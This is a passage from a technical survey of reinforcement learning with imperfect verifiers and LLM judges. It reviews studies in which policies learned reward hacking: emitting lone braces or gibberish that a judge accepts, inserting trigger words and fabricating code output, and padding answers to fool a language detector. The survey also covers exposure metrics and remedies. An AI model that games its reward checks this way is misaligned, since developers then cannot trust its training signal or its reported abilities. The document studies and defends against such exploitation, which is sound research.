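| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory's prediction. The theory also predicts that random errors change only the speed of training, not the final accuracy, but the experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Many training set-ups also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the theory predicts that the final accuracy depends on J, so longer training wouldn't close the gap.

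The two settings with a J of 0.3 had different results because their σ differs. At the start of training, the judge that rejects 70% of correct programs accepts only about 4% of all programs, so an accepted program stands out from its group. The judge that accepts 70% of wrong programs accepts about 74% overall. For groups of eight, as in the experiment, the average gap in advantage is about 0.75 with the strict judge and 0.60 with the lenient one. False positives can therefore do more harm than false negatives, even when the policy can't exploit them.

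### How much random error training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also trained a model to write Python, using 374 simple problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of responses. With no errors, their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.890 late in training. It scored within 1 percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, and 2.0 points lower with 30% inverted. At 40% and above, performance fell substantially.

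These losses are uncertain because the number of runs was small. With 20% of groups inverted, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the original. At 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points the right way, which explains why training tolerates the inversions.

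It is unusual for a judge to reverse all its verdicts on a question, and errors on single responses do more harm. The model's best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when the verdicts were inverted for 10% of groups, and 0.864 when they were inverted for 10% of individual responses. An isolated error can place a wrong response above the correct ones in its group, and averaging over groups doesn't fully undo this. The comparison is tentative because the 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

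Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This suggests that the policy was exploiting the smaller judge. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing programs, but a larger share of the programs accepted by the smaller judge actually failed. The team had only one run per judge, though, and did not identify what the policy was exploiting.

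### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the response's format or a keyword in it. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can't influence random ones.

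The researchers used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added one faulty rule at a time to the program. They trained two models for 500 steps with four responses to each question, then measured how often the models answered new questions correctly.

| Fault added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 21% | 16% |
| None | 86% | 94% |
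| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, though OLMo still ended up well behind in the run where half of its correct answers were rejected. Systematic false positives were much more harmful. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50, so there were almost no reward differences within groups to learn from, and the models stopped improving.

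The two keywords had different effects because of the text that came with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually worked out the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote lines of code and then invented the output. In one example, the policy gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that responses containing a phrase would have if a perfect checker graded them. A negative value means responses with the phrase are worse than average. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same value, −0.13 and −0.14, but the model initially used the first in 12.8% of its responses and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" reduced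 true accuracy to 2%, as the model just repeated its instructions. Rewarding "let me verify" had almost no effect, and the model reached 89% accuracy and gave correct answers without the phrase. For phrases that accompanied good responses, accuracy usually stopped rising below its normal level but didn't collapse.

The overall error rate at the start would not have predicted these results. Training can collapse under a checker with a keyword rule even if its false positive rate is very low at first and J is therefore close to 1. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of only 0.5, yet it just slows training. In another test, the researchers halved the range of wrong values the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome worse.

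False negatives can be very common without causing a collapse. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead added repeated English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its answers.

This study used artificial faults and a narrow task, but it shows which properties of an error matter. Some systematic false positives are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems. These false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy evidently hadn't learned to trigger them.

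### A better judge on paper, a worse one in training

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with real judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with rewards based on Math-Verify and a judge that checked only the responses Math-Verify rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded the Qwen model's responses to 1,000 training questions, and the researchers used its verdicts as an "oracle" to determine whether the responses deserved their rewards.

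One of the judges was the study's own R1-Distill-Verifier, which had better static precision and recall than its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table shows the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint. Before training, the average was 41.0.

| Source of the reward | Policy's best score | Did the reward part from the oracle's? |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | No |
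| Math-Verify, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | No |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 57.0 | No |
| Math-Verify, then R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | Yes |

With R1-Distill-Verifier, the training reward surged around step 450, and the oracle's reward later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of meaningless text. The best score of 55.6 does not reflect this collapse because it comes from a good checkpoint.

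The same thing happened on two other datasets. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the rewards diverged at step 400, and the policy's best score was 55.5, versus 58.7 with rules alone. On general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. The policy's score on a science benchmark fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9%, while training with rules alone raised it to 41.4%.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, in place of the generative judge. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout. At the end of training, the policy scored 21.7% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, while the policies in the table scored between 15.3% and 20.4% at their best checkpoints. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with xVerify's resistance to content-free responses in static tests.

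However, such static tests did not predict every result. The DeepSeek base model and general-verifier had both accepted some content-free responses, yet the policy exploited neither. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find the DeepSeek judge's flaws. If so, a judge's risk depends partly on the policy being trained.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it earns per training step at the start:

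exposure = responses per step × share of responses showing the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A policy has far less chance to learn a response that fools the judge if it rarely writes that response. R1-Distill-Verifier accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 61% of problems. If a policy writes 256 responses per step and 4% of them are this phrase, that is about 10 responses, and the judge rewards about 6 of them. If only 0.3% are this phrase, the judge rewards about one every two steps, even though its false positive rate is the same.

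To test whether exposure predicts exploitation, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven judges. The model hardly ever produced any of the 14 patterns on its own, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with a share replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers varied its share across three versions of the model to keep the amount planted separate from the judge's tendency to accept the pattern.

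There were 36 main runs. In 24 of them, four judges each graded three versions of the policy on hard problems and on easy ones. In nine more, three other judges graded the same three versions on hard problems only, to test whether the findings carried over. The last three were controls with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps. A separate rule-based checker, which had no influence on training, recorded whether answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when two consecutive tests showed a rise of at least 5 percentage points in the share of responses that contained the pattern and were wrong but which the judge approved.

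In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produced the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in six runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it had neither.

The researchers also measured how well different scores separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the first four judges. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where random guessing scores 0.5.

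| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate for the pattern | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | 0.379 |

The result for static accuracy is below 0.5, so exploitation was somewhat more common with judges that scored higher on ordinary answers. But the comparison included only four judges, with balanced accuracies from 93.3% to 98.5%, so it doesn't show that accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit. Static accuracy was also bound to do poorly on part of this test, because a single accuracy figure can't indicate which of 14 patterns the policy will exploit. The policy never exploited the most accurate judge, xVerify-0.5B. It exploited the next most accurate, R1-Distill-Verifier (97.9%), in all three runs on hard problems, and that judge's base model (93.3%) in one of three.

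The acceptance rate alone predicted exploitation almost as well as exposure did, so testing a judge on a list of content-free responses already reveals much of the risk. Exposure better predicts which weakness the policy will find first, and when. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The higher the exposure, the sooner exploitation began, after the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. For the example with about six rewarded responses per step, the fitted formula predicts that exploitation starts at about step 43.

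They then used exposure to predict which pattern would be exploited first in ten further runs. In four of these, a rule rejected one pattern to simulate a patched judge, and three of the predictions were correct. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and all six predictions were correct. Exposure predicts only the first pattern exploited, though. In some runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later. A developer who patches the most exposed weakness may therefore only delay the problem. In two of the runs with a patch, exploitation began just 10 and 20 steps later than before.

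All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses early in training. An accepted trick was therefore often the only rewarded response in its group and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the same judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, which may have contributed to the result.

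The study used one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and patterns researchers already knew about. Planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and none of the three control runs showed exploitation. The experiments therefore show which planted weakness a policy will find, but not how often policies find weaknesses that nobody planted. The runs by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues show that policies can find such weaknesses. A team can calculate exposure only for patterns it has thought to look for, and a larger policy may discover others.

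### Evidence that static accuracy does matter

A judge with very low static accuracy is still a poor choice. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment from the *VerifyBench* paper by Yan and colleagues in which training with judges that scored 81% or less on the static benchmark left the policy worse than before, while training with judges that scored 92% or more improved it. This gives developers only a rough guide, because the threshold could be anywhere between the two figures.

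Training with the judges that were 81% accurate did more harm than random errors would explain. On this balanced benchmark, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, and Rad and colleagues' policy improved even at a J of 0.3. Either these judges made errors that the policy could exploit, or they were much less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark.

When a judge is already accurate, making it more accurate on a static benchmark may do little to improve the policy it trains. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Most of Math-Verify's errors are false negatives, which tend to slow learning rather than misdirect it, so correcting them may not change the final result much. Gupta and Joshi also mention a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised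 reward models on a static benchmark but trained better policies.

### What the remedies gain

In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, using rules first and a judge second raised the policy's score by 2.3 points over rules alone and added 25.7% to the training time. On general science, where Math-Verify rejects more of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. TinyV, the small checker that Xu and colleagues trained, does the same job but adds less training time. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer, but nobody has reported how often it accepts wrong answers.

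Running a rule-based checker before the judge doesn't prevent exploitation. An answer that is only a brace fails the rules and goes to the judge, which may accept it. The run that collapsed with R1-Distill-Verifier also applied rules first. The choice of judge therefore matters more than whether a rule-based checker comes before it, and the evidence so far favours a discriminative verifier such as xVerify.

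Another remedy is to correct for the judge's known error rates. One version replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

On average, a correct response then earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect judge. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for pass rates, applied to single verdicts, and it is just as unstable when J is small. The correction also has to come after GRPO's normalisation, because otherwise subtracting the group mean would cancel the FPR term and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel J.

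Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues report a gain of up to 6.7 points, but they estimated the error rates from fabricated answers, so their correction depends on fabricated and natural errors being equally hard to detect. Zhu and Kang found that a correction failed on wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested these corrections on errors that a policy can trigger. They would probably fail there too, since they assume constant error rates.

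A third approach is to train the judge on the responses that fool it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But another search found new tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Using a trusted checker occasionally can also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough for most of the faults that had stalled learning, but preventing the "python" collapse required it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer with a perfect checker for half of all training steps would have much less need for a judge.

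### What to measure and report

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that use imperfect rewards. Its most important item is the judge's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The starting rates show whether the verification set was representative, and the final rates show whether the policy has moved towards responses the judge gets wrong. In this section's opening example, the false positive rate would have risen from 4.9% to 85%, while the judge's score on any fixed set stayed the same.

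They also recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward. Huang and colleagues detected the problem at step 450 this way, when the training reward alone suggested rapid progress. Researchers should report results for both the best and final checkpoints, because the best one can come from before a collapse. They should also deliberately try to fool language-model judges, and give the judge's exact version and settings.

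For the policy, Gupta and Joshi ask for results from more than one model family, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. They also ask for a comparison run with random rewards. In one study, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without that comparison, an almost useless judge could have appeared to work well. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but some suspect that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems.

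The trusted reward needs checking too. GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as the oracle, marked some content-free responses as correct in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rule-based checker on questions with whole-number answers. The checker agreed with human labels on 195 of 200 responses. The other five were correct answers that the policy had not put in the required box.
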